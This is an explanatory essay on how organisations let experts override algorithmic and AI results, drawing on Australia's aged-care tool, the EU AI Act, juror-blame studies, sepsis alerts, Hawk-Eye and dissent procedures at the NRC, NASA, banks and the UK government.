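People with the clearest grievances are the most likely to ask for a review, so it would be wrong to conclude that 59% of all classifications are mistaken. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and at that pace fewer than 1% of people assessed since November would have asked for a review. Some of the others were presumably satisfied, but some may have been too ill or too tired to ask.

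The reviews probably don't measure the algorithm's errors either. If reviewers, like delegates, have to accept its result, they can change a classification only by correcting the answers it was based on. A person whose answers were all accurate would get the same classification again, even if it suited her badly.

So the ban moved the work of disputing a result from assessors to the older people they assess. An assessor who has spent three hours with someone could explain in a paragraph why the result looks wrong, but the client has to find out how to request a review and then make the case without the assessor's training.

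#### Editing the answers

As a partial remedy, the department began letting delegates send finalized assessments back for changes on June 29, 2026, and see the old and new results side by side, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Until then, a finalized assessment was locked, even if the assessor later noticed a mistake. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, said the change was "not really a fix" and would create extra work so that the department didn't have to admit to a problem.

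The change does help when the assessor forgot to record that a client had fallen twice in a month. But when every answer is accurate and the result still looks wrong, it gives her a reason to alter the answers until the tool produces the level she wants. The client may then get suitable care, but the records will describe someone frailer than the client is. The department says it monitors the results to refine the algorithm, and altered answers would hide the errors it needs to find. No published evidence shows how often assessors do this, but letting them override the result and record their real reason would remove the temptation.

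#### The Ombudsman and the new review route

Opposition senator Anne Ruston proposed a law to let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result. It passed the Senate although the governing Labor Party opposed it, and the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, promised his own form of human oversight, according to Egan (2026) in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. The government also set aside $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*.

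On October 26, 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law still gave assessors no power to replace the system's results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman also found that public information didn't adequately explain how answers led to a classification, and that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The first was to provide plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules, and the second was to have a body audit automated decisions.

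The department published information about the classification algorithm on October 6. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result. The department also cited its trials, but the Ombudsman pointed out that both the tool and the law had changed since.

According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman didn't check whether the classifications were clinically correct or measure how often people got a wrong one. The report's findings therefore concern fairness and openness. They don't show that assessors would do better than the algorithm, so they don't establish that overrides would improve results.

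The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances is expected to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is expected to report in the first half of that year.

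The department has some reason to worry about adding work. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the national auditor's page *Aged care single assessment system*. Still, if assessors escalated 5% of 200,000 assessments a year and each escalation took two hours, the extra work would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time staff. The government has awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts for these assessments, so it could probably afford that.

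Escalation would also keep decisions more consistent than letting assessors override the tool freely. A small team that saw every disputed case could apply one standard across the country. If it kept agreeing with assessors about people with the same condition, the department would know which rule to change. Such a change came slowly for people with motor neurone disease, who got a separate priority pathway in June 2026 after the tool had repeatedly failed to recognize how urgent their cases were.

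### What a demand for reasons does

Even asking experts for written reasons can discourage them from overriding a wrong result, though it can also make them think before overriding a right one. Override rates alone can't separate these effects from cases where the expert simply agreed with the tool.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Explanations included a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. If these explanations are right, dropping the requirement for a written justification would have changed little, because clerks would still have been short of time or trusted the computer.

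To see what the rate leaves open, write it as a product:

override rate = share of cases in which the clerk disagrees × share of disagreements the clerk acts on

An override rate of 1% could mean that clerks disagreed with the AI in 1% of cases and changed the category every time, or that they disagreed in 20% of cases and acted on one disagreement in 20. The first would be no cause for concern if the clerks were good judges of the cases, but in the second, 19 of every 20 disagreements would have gone unrecorded.

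In Kentucky, judges departed from the recommendation much more often. A 2011 law made release without money bail the presumption for defendants whom an algorithm scored as low or moderate risk, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Legal scholar Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed their practice at first but then drifted back toward their old habits. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges in whiter counties followed the presumption more often, and that judges were more likely to depart from it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones.

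These judges had to give reasons for departing from the presumption, but they still departed from it, and did not do so even-handedly. A judge can justify holding almost anyone by citing flight risk. Reasons are more useful when someone compares them across cases, because a phrase that sounds sensible in one file may appear mostly in the files of Black defendants.

Neither Poland nor Kentucky ran an experiment to test the effect of requiring written reasons. Polish clerks and Kentucky judges also differ in status and job security, and those differences may explain more of the contrast between them than any form they had to fill in.

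#### Separating the writing from the agreement

A company can use double reading to separate the effect of seeing the AI result from the effect of having to justify an override. The expert records a judgment before seeing the AI result, then reviews the case again with it. The company should randomly assign half the cases to require a written justification for an override and let experts override with a click in the other half. For example, experts might initially disagree with the AI in 10% of cases in both halves, then override it in 6% of cases when a click is enough and 2% when they have to write a justification.

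The AI result then accounts for the fall from 10% to 6%, because some experts changed their minds or deferred to it. The writing requirement accounts for the fall from 6% to 2%. The company still has to find out whether the experts who dropped their overrides at that stage were right. The form was useful if most of those overrides were mistakes, but if most were correct, it left errors in place to save a few minutes of reading.

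### Asking for reasons on both sides

An article in *The BMJ* in May 2026 argued that clinicians have to document a decision to override an AI result but not a decision to accept one. This gives busy clinicians a reason unrelated to the patient to accept the result. If a clinician disagrees with four of the 40 results she handles each day and needs 15 minutes to justify each override, overriding all four takes an hour that she would save by accepting them.

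One remedy is to ask the expert for one line of justification whether she accepts or overrides the AI's result. At a minute each, 40 lines take 40 minutes, and agreeing saves her no time. She also has a record of why she accepted a result that later proves wrong.

The line should name a fact about the case that the expert checked herself, such as "second plant's furnace confirmed with supplier, May 3", because "agree with AI" gives readers no useful information. An honest "did not check" is also useful, because the company can then count how many results go unexamined. But people who write 40 lines a day will start pasting them or have a chatbot write them. To limit that, the software could ask for a line in a random tenth of cases, and only after the expert has decided. This would take about four minutes a day and favor neither accepting nor overriding the AI result, but most overrides would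 then have no explanation.

Symmetry isn't always an improvement. When the AI is usually right and experts' overrides are usually wrong, making overrides slightly harder may reduce errors. To find out, a company could give four groups the same AI results, some with planted mistakes, and vary which decisions need a reason. The results might look like this, with the last two columns applying each group's rates to 1,000 real decisions in which the AI is wrong 50 times:

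| Reasons required for | Flawed results overridden | Sound results overridden | AI errors let through | Sound results replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 10% | 25 | 95 |
| Overriding only | 35% | 5% | 32.5 | 47.5 |
| Accepting only | 60% | 18% | 20 | 171 |
| Both | 52% | 8% | 24 | 76 |

In this invented example, requiring reasons only for overrides leaves the fewest mistakes, 80 compared with 100 when reasons are required for both accepting and overriding. But it lets through more of the AI's errors. Requiring reasons for both is better if letting an AI error through is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as replacing a sound result. That seems likely in a hospital, where a missed error might kill someone and an unnecessary override might lead to another blood test, but unlikely when sorting invoices.

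The test needs about 136 flawed results in each group to distinguish 35% from 52%, by the formula used earlier for comparing two kinds of dispute. A department that can't run a test that large could compare only the two groups it is choosing between, requiring reasons for overrides in one and for every decision in the other.

### When there is no time to escalate

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 that a computer had flagged one of his patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the hospital's protocol, the alert required staff to give her a large amount of intravenous fluid at once. Hart found that she was on dialysis and her kidneys might not cope with the fluid. He told the supervising nurse, who instructed him to follow the protocol. Hart refused, and the treatment changed only after a doctor stepped in.

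Hart was able to escalate, but his first attempt failed. The supervisor could point to a written protocol, while Hart had only his own examination of the patient. If no doctor had been nearby, he would have had to choose between obeying an instruction he thought dangerous and refusing it on his own authority. Requiring him to give written reasons on a form would have been no better, because nobody should stop to fill one in while a patient's blood pressure is falling.

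A hospital rule could let any qualified person pause an automatically triggered treatment for a few minutes by stating one fact the alert may have missed, such as that the patient is on dialysis. This takes a few seconds to say, and a doctor can confirm it at the bedside. The doctor would then have to decide whether to continue the treatment, and the hospital would review the case within days.

Hart's account is a single case, told by the person who objected. Sepsis also kills quickly, and a nurse who stops the fluids on a mistaken hunch could do serious harm. The audit should count the patients who deteriorated during a pause as well as those a pause protected. It should also include alerts that staff obeyed, or the hospital would miss the dialysis patients whom nobody noticed.

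The same approach can work in the supplier dispute if the decision is due on Thursday and the furnace question can't be settled until Friday. The director could let the engineer pause the cancellation of the smaller supplier's contract for two days without first proving that claim seven is false. If the engineer often used such pauses without good cause, the log would show it.

### What European law requires

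Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

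The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which it calls automation bias. It sets no test for whether they do, and awareness may not help much if it comes only from a general warning like the one that made no difference to the medical students using ChatGPT. A seeded-error test would give a company better evidence that its overseers can catch a wrong result.

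The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 lets an organization choose whether to require escalation, require written reasons, or allow free overriding with an audit. A complete ban on overriding is much harder to reconcile with it. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and an official whom the law forbids to change a result lacks that authority.

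A European government that copied Australia's tool might still be exempt from these duties. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. If officials had written every scoring rule, the tool would probably fall outside the Act, but if software had derived the rules from the 22,000 assessments, it might well fall inside. Either way, the older person would get the same classification, and her assessor would be unable to correct it.

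## Protecting dissenting experts and settling disputes

Permission to override an AI result doesn't protect an expert who uses it and turns out to be wrong. Her superiors may forgive a mistake that the AI also made more easily than one it had warned her about. Following or contradicting an AI can end in four ways:

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | The result is good, and nobody thinks about her part in it | She is wrong, but so was the AI |
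| She contradicts it | She is wrong, and the record shows that the AI had the answer | She prevents a mistake that nobody may ever hear about |

### How jurors assign blame

Researchers have measured some of this blame in medicine. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 adults acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. They decided whether he had met his duty of care. Some read that no AI was involved, some that the AI had missed the problem too, and some that the AI had found it. The researchers also told some jurors how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

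| What the jurors read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Sharing a mistake with the AI made no clear difference to how many jurors blamed the radiologist, but more blamed him when he contradicted a correct AI. In the brain-bleed case, the share who did so was almost 17 points higher than with no AI. Telling jurors the AI's error rates removed that increase. In the cancer case, the share was only about six points lower when jurors were told the error rates, a difference that could easily be chance with some 136 jurors in each group. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities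 for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic once they learn that it makes mistakes.

But the jurors may have been too forgiving. If 5% of such scans show a bleed and half of the AI's alarms are false, an alarm raises the chance of a bleed from 5% to 50%, which is a strong reason for a doctor to look again before prescribing a blood thinner. An error rate helps decision-makers only if they also know how common the problem is overall.

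Error rates also don't necessarily make experts more willing to disagree. Suppose an expert faces a yes-or-no question in which both mistakes do equal harm, and she only wants to avoid blame. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong, B the blame for wrongly contradicting it and A the blame for wrongly following it. She contradicts the AI only when

B(1 − q) < Aq, or q > B/(A + B)

With the brain-bleed figures of 72.9% and 50%, q has to exceed 59%, although 50% would be enough if she cared only about the right answer. Telling jurors the error rates lowers the figures to 48.8% and 34%, but the threshold stays at 59% because both figures fall by about the same proportion. The cancer figures give a threshold of 55% without error rates and 56% with them.

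The risks are more lopsided for radiologists. A missed bleed can lead to a lawsuit, but a false alarm usually leads only to more tests. Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that false alarms cause patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up care.

Wrong AI results lead experts into mistakes. In the chest X-ray pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI, but 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported nothing abnormal. Their false alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to at least 80.5% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

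### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI

Double reading can reduce the blame. In a follow-up experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people acting as jurors read about the missed brain bleed, which the AI had again flagged correctly. For about half of them, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, and for the others he read it first without AI and then again with the AI result. He missed the bleed in both cases. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) blamed him after a single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after a double reading.

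AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that 53% is close to the figure for cases without AI. If the blame for sharing the AI's mistake stayed at 50%, the threshold in the calculation above would fall from 59% to 51%. Double reading would then remove most of the pressure to agree, unlike disclosing error rates. The 50% is an assumption, though, because the experiment didn't include a case in which the AI also missed the bleed.

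It is also unclear why jurors were more lenient. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but this radiologist had rejected the AI's answer. Jurors may have valued the independent first opinion, or just the extra care of looking twice. Researchers could test this by adding a radiologist who reads the scan twice, seeing the AI result both times. If jurors blamed him as much as the one who read it once, the independent first opinion would explain the leniency.

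Neither experiment shows how people treat justified dissent, because the radiologist was wrong in every version. Patients who get the right diagnosis don't sue, so jurors never see cases in which a radiologist correctly overruled an AI. The experiments also used short written cases, with no lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion among jurors. A boss who has worked with someone for years may judge that person differently than a stranger would.

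Less blame isn't always an improvement either. In these stories, the AI was right and a patient suffered brain damage. An organization should use double reading because it shows how the expert reached her opinion, not because it excuses her mistakes. Double reading would take the engineer about five minutes. The manager would ask her, before she opened the report, whether the second plant could take over production, and she would write down her answer and how sure she was.

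### Pressure from employers

Most experts are more likely to be disciplined by a manager than to face a jury. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that managed care for older patients after they left hospital. naviHealth used an older, non-generative algorithm to predict how long each patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation center. According to STAT, managers first told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days and later tightened the target to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

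If a case manager had 50 patients with an average predicted stay of 16 days, the predictions would total 800 days, and a 1% target would let her differ from that total by eight days. One patient who needed nine extra days would put her over the limit, unless another went home earlier than predicted. A target like this works almost like a ban on overrides, even if the rules let staff use their judgment.

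The company replied that it used the tool as a guide to the care a patient might need, not to decide coverage, which it based on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Patients' families sued, and in February 2025 a federal judge let part of their case go ahead. Both accounts could be accurate if doctors made the formal decisions while managers judged other staff by how closely they matched the prediction. An auditor checking whether experts are free to disagree should therefore read their performance targets as well as the override rule.

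Sometimes the employer and the expert disagree about what the rule is. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis, but she was sure it had failed to account for his leukemia. She believed she needed a doctor's approval to override it and might face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood, which put him at risk of infection, and the test was negative.

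UC Davis replied that it recommends the blood test but doesn't require it, and disciplines nurses only for overrides that blatantly violate standards of care. If so, Beebe's patient had an unnecessary blood test because a nurse didn't know, or didn't trust, the hospital's policy. A hospital can check whether its nurses know and trust its policy in an afternoon, by asking ten of them what would happen if they ignored an alert.

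A nurses' union survey suggests that other nurses have faced situations like Beebe's. Of 1,042 nurses, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against a patient's interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the system, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue, and the survey doesn't show how often the nurses were right. A nurse who trains others at a Michigan hospital has the opposite concern, that younger colleagues often trust the algorithm over what they see.

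### How the prospect of correction changes mistakes

Experts also adapt to the way an organization corrects them. The clearest evidence comes from professional tennis, which in 2006 introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that uses a measuring algorithm, not generative AI. Officials call each ball in or out without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, and a player can then challenge the call. If the result differs from the call, everyone in the stadium sees it.

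*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both groups, so the comparison includes mistakes that nobody challenged. For balls up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

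The likely reason is that a mistaken "out" call is more awkward to correct. It stops play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. After a mistaken "in" call, play continues and the correction settles who won the point. Within matches, officials also shifted their calls away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and they shifted further after a mistaken "out" call.

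Officials showed no sign of becoming careless because a machine would catch their mistakes. Within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 points lower under review, though that difference could be due to chance. The shift between types of mistake is less certain than the main figures suggest, because tournaments didn't adopt the system at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the gap between the two changes shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

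An organization that reviews only objections creates a similar incentive. If the engineer objects and is wrong, the director corrects her in front of her colleagues, but if she keeps quiet about a false claim, nobody may ever find out. She can therefore avoid public correction by objecting less, without being any more careful. This is another reason to audit a random sample of the AI-endorsed conclusions that experts accepted, and to give mistakes found there the same attention as mistaken objections.

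Almog and colleagues also show why a company should account for such reactions before deciding how much to spend on review. If both kinds of remaining mistake do equal harm and corrections are free, accounting for the officials' changed behavior justifies spending about 32% more on review. If a remaining mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, accounting for that behavior justifies spending less.

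### Four procedures for settling a dispute

Some organizations have formal procedures for handling disagreements between experts and the people in charge. The four below all limit what an expert has to risk to be heard, though none was designed for AI.

#### The US nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for dissent. Staff can refuse to endorse a draft, which the agency calls non-concurrence, or file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), any employee or contractor can file an opinion after trying to settle the matter informally. A panel of specialists who had no part in the original decision reviews the opinion, and the person filing can suggest panel members. A senior manager then decides. Employees can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to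 the commissioners, but contractors cannot appeal.

The directive lets the dissenter prepare the case during working hours. It bans reprisals and tells managers not to rate anyone lower for taking part. A dissenter who wants to stay anonymous can ask a manager to file for them, though the agency warns that it can't always keep the name secret. Once the decision is final, the dissenter has to carry out any work it requires, even if they still disagree.

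The NRC used to aim for a decision within 135 working days, more than six months, and sometimes took longer. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 working days. Staff now rank each case by its importance for safety, and those assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended matching the response to the issue's importance for safety.

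A faster answer helps a dissenter, because a plan may be hard to reverse after six months. But there is little evidence that the agency can be both fast and thorough. The agency had tried the new process twice, averaging 7.5 working days. Both cases were objections to drafts, for which the old process took 59 days. The 2023 directive had warned against letting the schedule drive the review.

Staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. Fear may be part of the reason. In a 2013 survey of employees who had filed formal objections to drafts, 75% reported poor performance reviews afterwards and 63% felt excluded from work activities, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32% thought that managers had fully considered their views. The inspector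 general confirmed several of the complaints about poor reviews.

Utility Dive reported in 2018 that everyone who answered a 2016 survey about differing professional opinions had felt excluded and passed over for advancement. Lochbaum obtained the unredacted results and noted in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) that "everyone" could have been a single person. Lochbaum, who worked for an advocacy group, put more weight on a 2015 survey of the whole agency, in which only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

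The agency's study, released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal may keep employees quiet, but its data didn't conclusively show that reprisal was widespread. Managers agreed to act on seven of the study's nine proposals. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* includes a plan for neutral fact-finding when someone alleges retaliation. The 2023 directive refers to a separate policy for such complaints.

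The procedure matters more now because the agency is rewriting many of its rules under a 2025 presidential order. Two senior members of Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked for every formal dissent on these changes and management's response to each, in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September. Requests like this are one way a written dissent can still be useful after the dissenter loses.

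#### NASA after Columbia

While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, engineers wanted pictures of its wing, which a piece of foam had struck during launch. Managers turned them down. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found that the burden had been on the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, as it had been for the Challenger engineers 17 years earlier.

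NASA then set up technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. These specialists report through their own chain of command, not to the manager of the project they review, so the person who wants to launch doesn't control their careers. The agency's project rules also allow any team member to file a formal dissent. The next manager up decides, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. The rules set no single deadline, but in urgent cases people can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards.

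A dissenter can still lose the dispute. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off again. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the astronauts could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men didn't appeal. Discovery landed safely, but risky launches usually succeed, so the outcome doesn't prove that Griffin was right. Scolese later served as NASA's acting head, so his dissent evidently didn't end his career, but a junior engineer might have risked more by dissenting.

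#### Challenging models at banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate risks and price loans. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance that asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who didn't build them. According to the guidance, these people need the competence to find a model's flaws, incentives that don't depend on approving it, and enough influence to get it changed.

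Reviewers examine a model before the bank relies on it and return to it periodically, so criticism is a normal part of their job and doesn't depend on an expert objecting first. Senior managers and the board are responsible for making the process work. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office clarified that banks with up to $30 billion in assets don't have to validate their models every year.

A case at JPMorgan Chase shows how the process can fail. In January 2012, reviewers who were independent of the people who built the model approved a new risk model for a trading unit in London, which lowered the unit's measured risk by about half. The model relied on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and one of the formulas was wrong. The unit later lost about $6 billion. The bank's own investigation found in 2013 that the unit had pressed for quick approval, and that this pressure may have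 made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws.

#### A written direction from a minister

In Britain, the top official of each government department answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the official thinks is improper, unworkable or poor value, the official can ask for a written direction. The minister then has to drop the plan or order it in writing. If the minister orders it, the official carries it out and responsibility passes to the minister. The department tells the national auditor and normally publishes the letters.

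In 2015 Richard Heaton, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, asked for a direction before paying £3 million to the charity Kids Company. Ministers gave it, and the charity closed within weeks. In 2022 Matthew Rycroft at the Home Office asked for a direction because he lacked evidence that a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough people to be good value. The Home Secretary ordered him to proceed. By the time a new government canceled the plan in 2024, it had cost about £700 million and only four people had gone, all volunteers.

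A direction doesn't stop a bad decision, but it prevents the decision-maker from blaming the expert later. It also takes very little time, since the official doesn't have to prove that the plan will fail. Only the most senior official can ask for one, and there are no good statistics on whether asking harms a career. A company could let any expert whose objection has failed make a similar request. The director would then sign a sentence such as "I have read the objection to claim seven and have decided to proceed."

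#### What to copy

| | Who can start it | Who decides | By when | What protects the dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulator | Any employee or contractor | A senior manager, after a panel review | Target of 11–21 working days | Working time, a ban on reprisals, filing through someone else |
| NASA | Any team member | The next manager up, then on appeal as far as the agency's head | No single deadline | Specialists with their own chain of command |
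| Banks | Independent reviewers | Senior managers, overseen by the board | Before use, then periodically | Criticism is their job |
| British government | A department's top official | The minister | Before the money is spent | A written order that transfers responsibility |

The nuclear procedure is the most open, but it relies most on rules against retaliation, which are hard to enforce when a manager can give other reasons for a poor review. NASA and the banks try to remove the motive for retaliation by separating experts from the people they criticize. A smaller company can't afford a second chain of command, but it can require a signature and have someone other than the proposer's boss settle disputes.

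### Assigned critics and real ones

A company can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan, whatever that person thinks of it, instead of waiting for someone to object. This protects the critic because everyone knows she is only playing a role, but knowing that can also make her arguments easier to dismiss.

Experiments generally find that sincere critics have more effect than assigned ones. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups with an assigned one. People who heard the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions, even when the other groups knew that their assigned critic agreed with the position she had to argue.

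In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey had employees and managers choose what to read before making an investment decision. Groups whose members sincerely disagreed chose more balanced material than groups that agreed from the start. Appointing a devil's advocate also helped, but less than sincere disagreement did. Charles Schwenk reviewed earlier experiments in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than simply following an expert's recommendation.

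These experiments were mostly short exercises that measured ideas, reading choices or performance on a set case. They don't show that sincere dissenters are more often right. The engineer has an advantage over an assigned critic because she knows about the furnace, while a colleague told to attack the report might spend an hour on the delivery figures.

A company can look for sincere dissent before appointing a devil's advocate. It could ask three people who know the supplier to write down separately, before seeing the report, whether the second plant could take over. If one of them writes "no", the company should hear from that person. If all three write "yes" and the stakes are high, it may be worth spending an hour with a devil's advocate.

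### AI reviewers

An AI model can also act as the critic, since it has no career to risk. The researchers who watched GPT-4 defend its answers to consultants recommended AI reviewers, which Walsh calls "judge agents". They didn't test any, but other researchers have.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize computer code. The model found more deliberately inserted mistakes than paid human reviewers did. For naturally occurring mistakes in a chatbot's code, evaluators preferred the model's criticism to a person's 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, but people who worked with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught more real mistakes than people working without it.

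Current models are far more capable than that one, so AI reviewers should now be even better at catching errors that are visible in the text or the files. But the curl project found that more correct reports can create more work for the people who assess them, which is another reason for the manager to run such checks before he circulates his report.

A chatbot that plays devil's advocate can also affect how people use AI advice. Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues (2024) added one to group discussions of an AI recommendation. When the chatbot argued against the recommendation rather than against the group's majority, groups showed signs of becoming better at judging when to rely on the AI. The chatbot did not make the task feel much more demanding.

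A second model used to check the first may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of test results, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A model is unlikely to catch a mistake it would have made itself. Using a model from another company may help, but Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

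AI reviewers are most useful for checking whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether the numbers add up. A human expert is still needed for facts that nobody has written down. The dispute should be decided by someone who is responsible for the result, rather than by the AI reviewer or the expert.

### A design for a company of 400 people

Suppose the manufacturer in the supplier dispute has 400 employees and about six serious disputes a month over AI-endorsed conclusions. It could adopt the procedure below. The times in it are invented, and the company should replace them with figures from its own log.

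| Deadline | Step | Time budgeted |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The expert files up to one page, naming one decisive claim and her reason for doubting it | 1 h |
| End of day 1 | The proposer supplies the source or withdraws the claim | 1 h |
| End of day 4 | The expert finishes her checks, and a colleague from another department looks at both sides' evidence | 3 h for the expert, 1.5 h for the colleague |
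| End of day 5 | The decider rules in writing, in one paragraph | 0.5 h |
| Total | | 7 h |

The deadlines are in working days. If the engineer files on Monday, the supplier's quality manager answers on Friday and the director has to decide by the following Monday. The company doesn't cancel the smaller supplier's contract in the meantime. If waiting would be dangerous, the decider can act at once and finish the procedure afterwards.

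If experts are right in a third of disputes, a seven-hour procedure is worthwhile when a mistake would lose the company more than 21 hours of work (7 ÷ ⅓). For smaller mistakes, the expert sends the proposer a two-line note and goes no further. Any dispute over something that could injure someone goes through the procedure regardless.

The file that comes with the report names the person who will settle any dispute, before anyone objects. For purchasing, that is the purchasing director. If she asked the chatbot herself or has already defended its answer, the finance director decides instead. The colleague who reviews the evidence gives an opinion but has no vote.

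If the facts are still unclear after five days, the decider uses the Challenger calculation. With the costs assumed there for the supplier dispute, she keeps the smaller supplier unless she is at least 90% sure that claim seven is true.

The expert or the proposer can appeal to the chief executive within two days, but only if they have a new fact or someone skipped a step. The chief executive then has three days to answer. If the expert loses, she can ask the decider to sign a statement that he read the objection and chose to proceed. The expert then helps carry out the decision, unless she thinks it puts someone in danger.

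Six disputes a month take 42 hours. The company spends another ten hours checking five randomly chosen conclusions that experts accepted, so that keeping quiet is no safer than objecting. The total is 52 hours, about a third of a full-time job. If experts are right in two of the six disputes and each error would have lost the company 40 hours, the disputes alone save 80 hours. This assumes that the procedure always finds the right answer and that the AI's conclusion would otherwise have stood.

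The expert's four hours replace other work, and her manager has to move a deadline if necessary. Otherwise, she wouldn't actually get the time. If she needs more, she asks the decider. When there are more disputes than the budget covers, the company starts with those where a mistake would do the most harm and puts the other disputed plans on hold if they would be hard to reverse.

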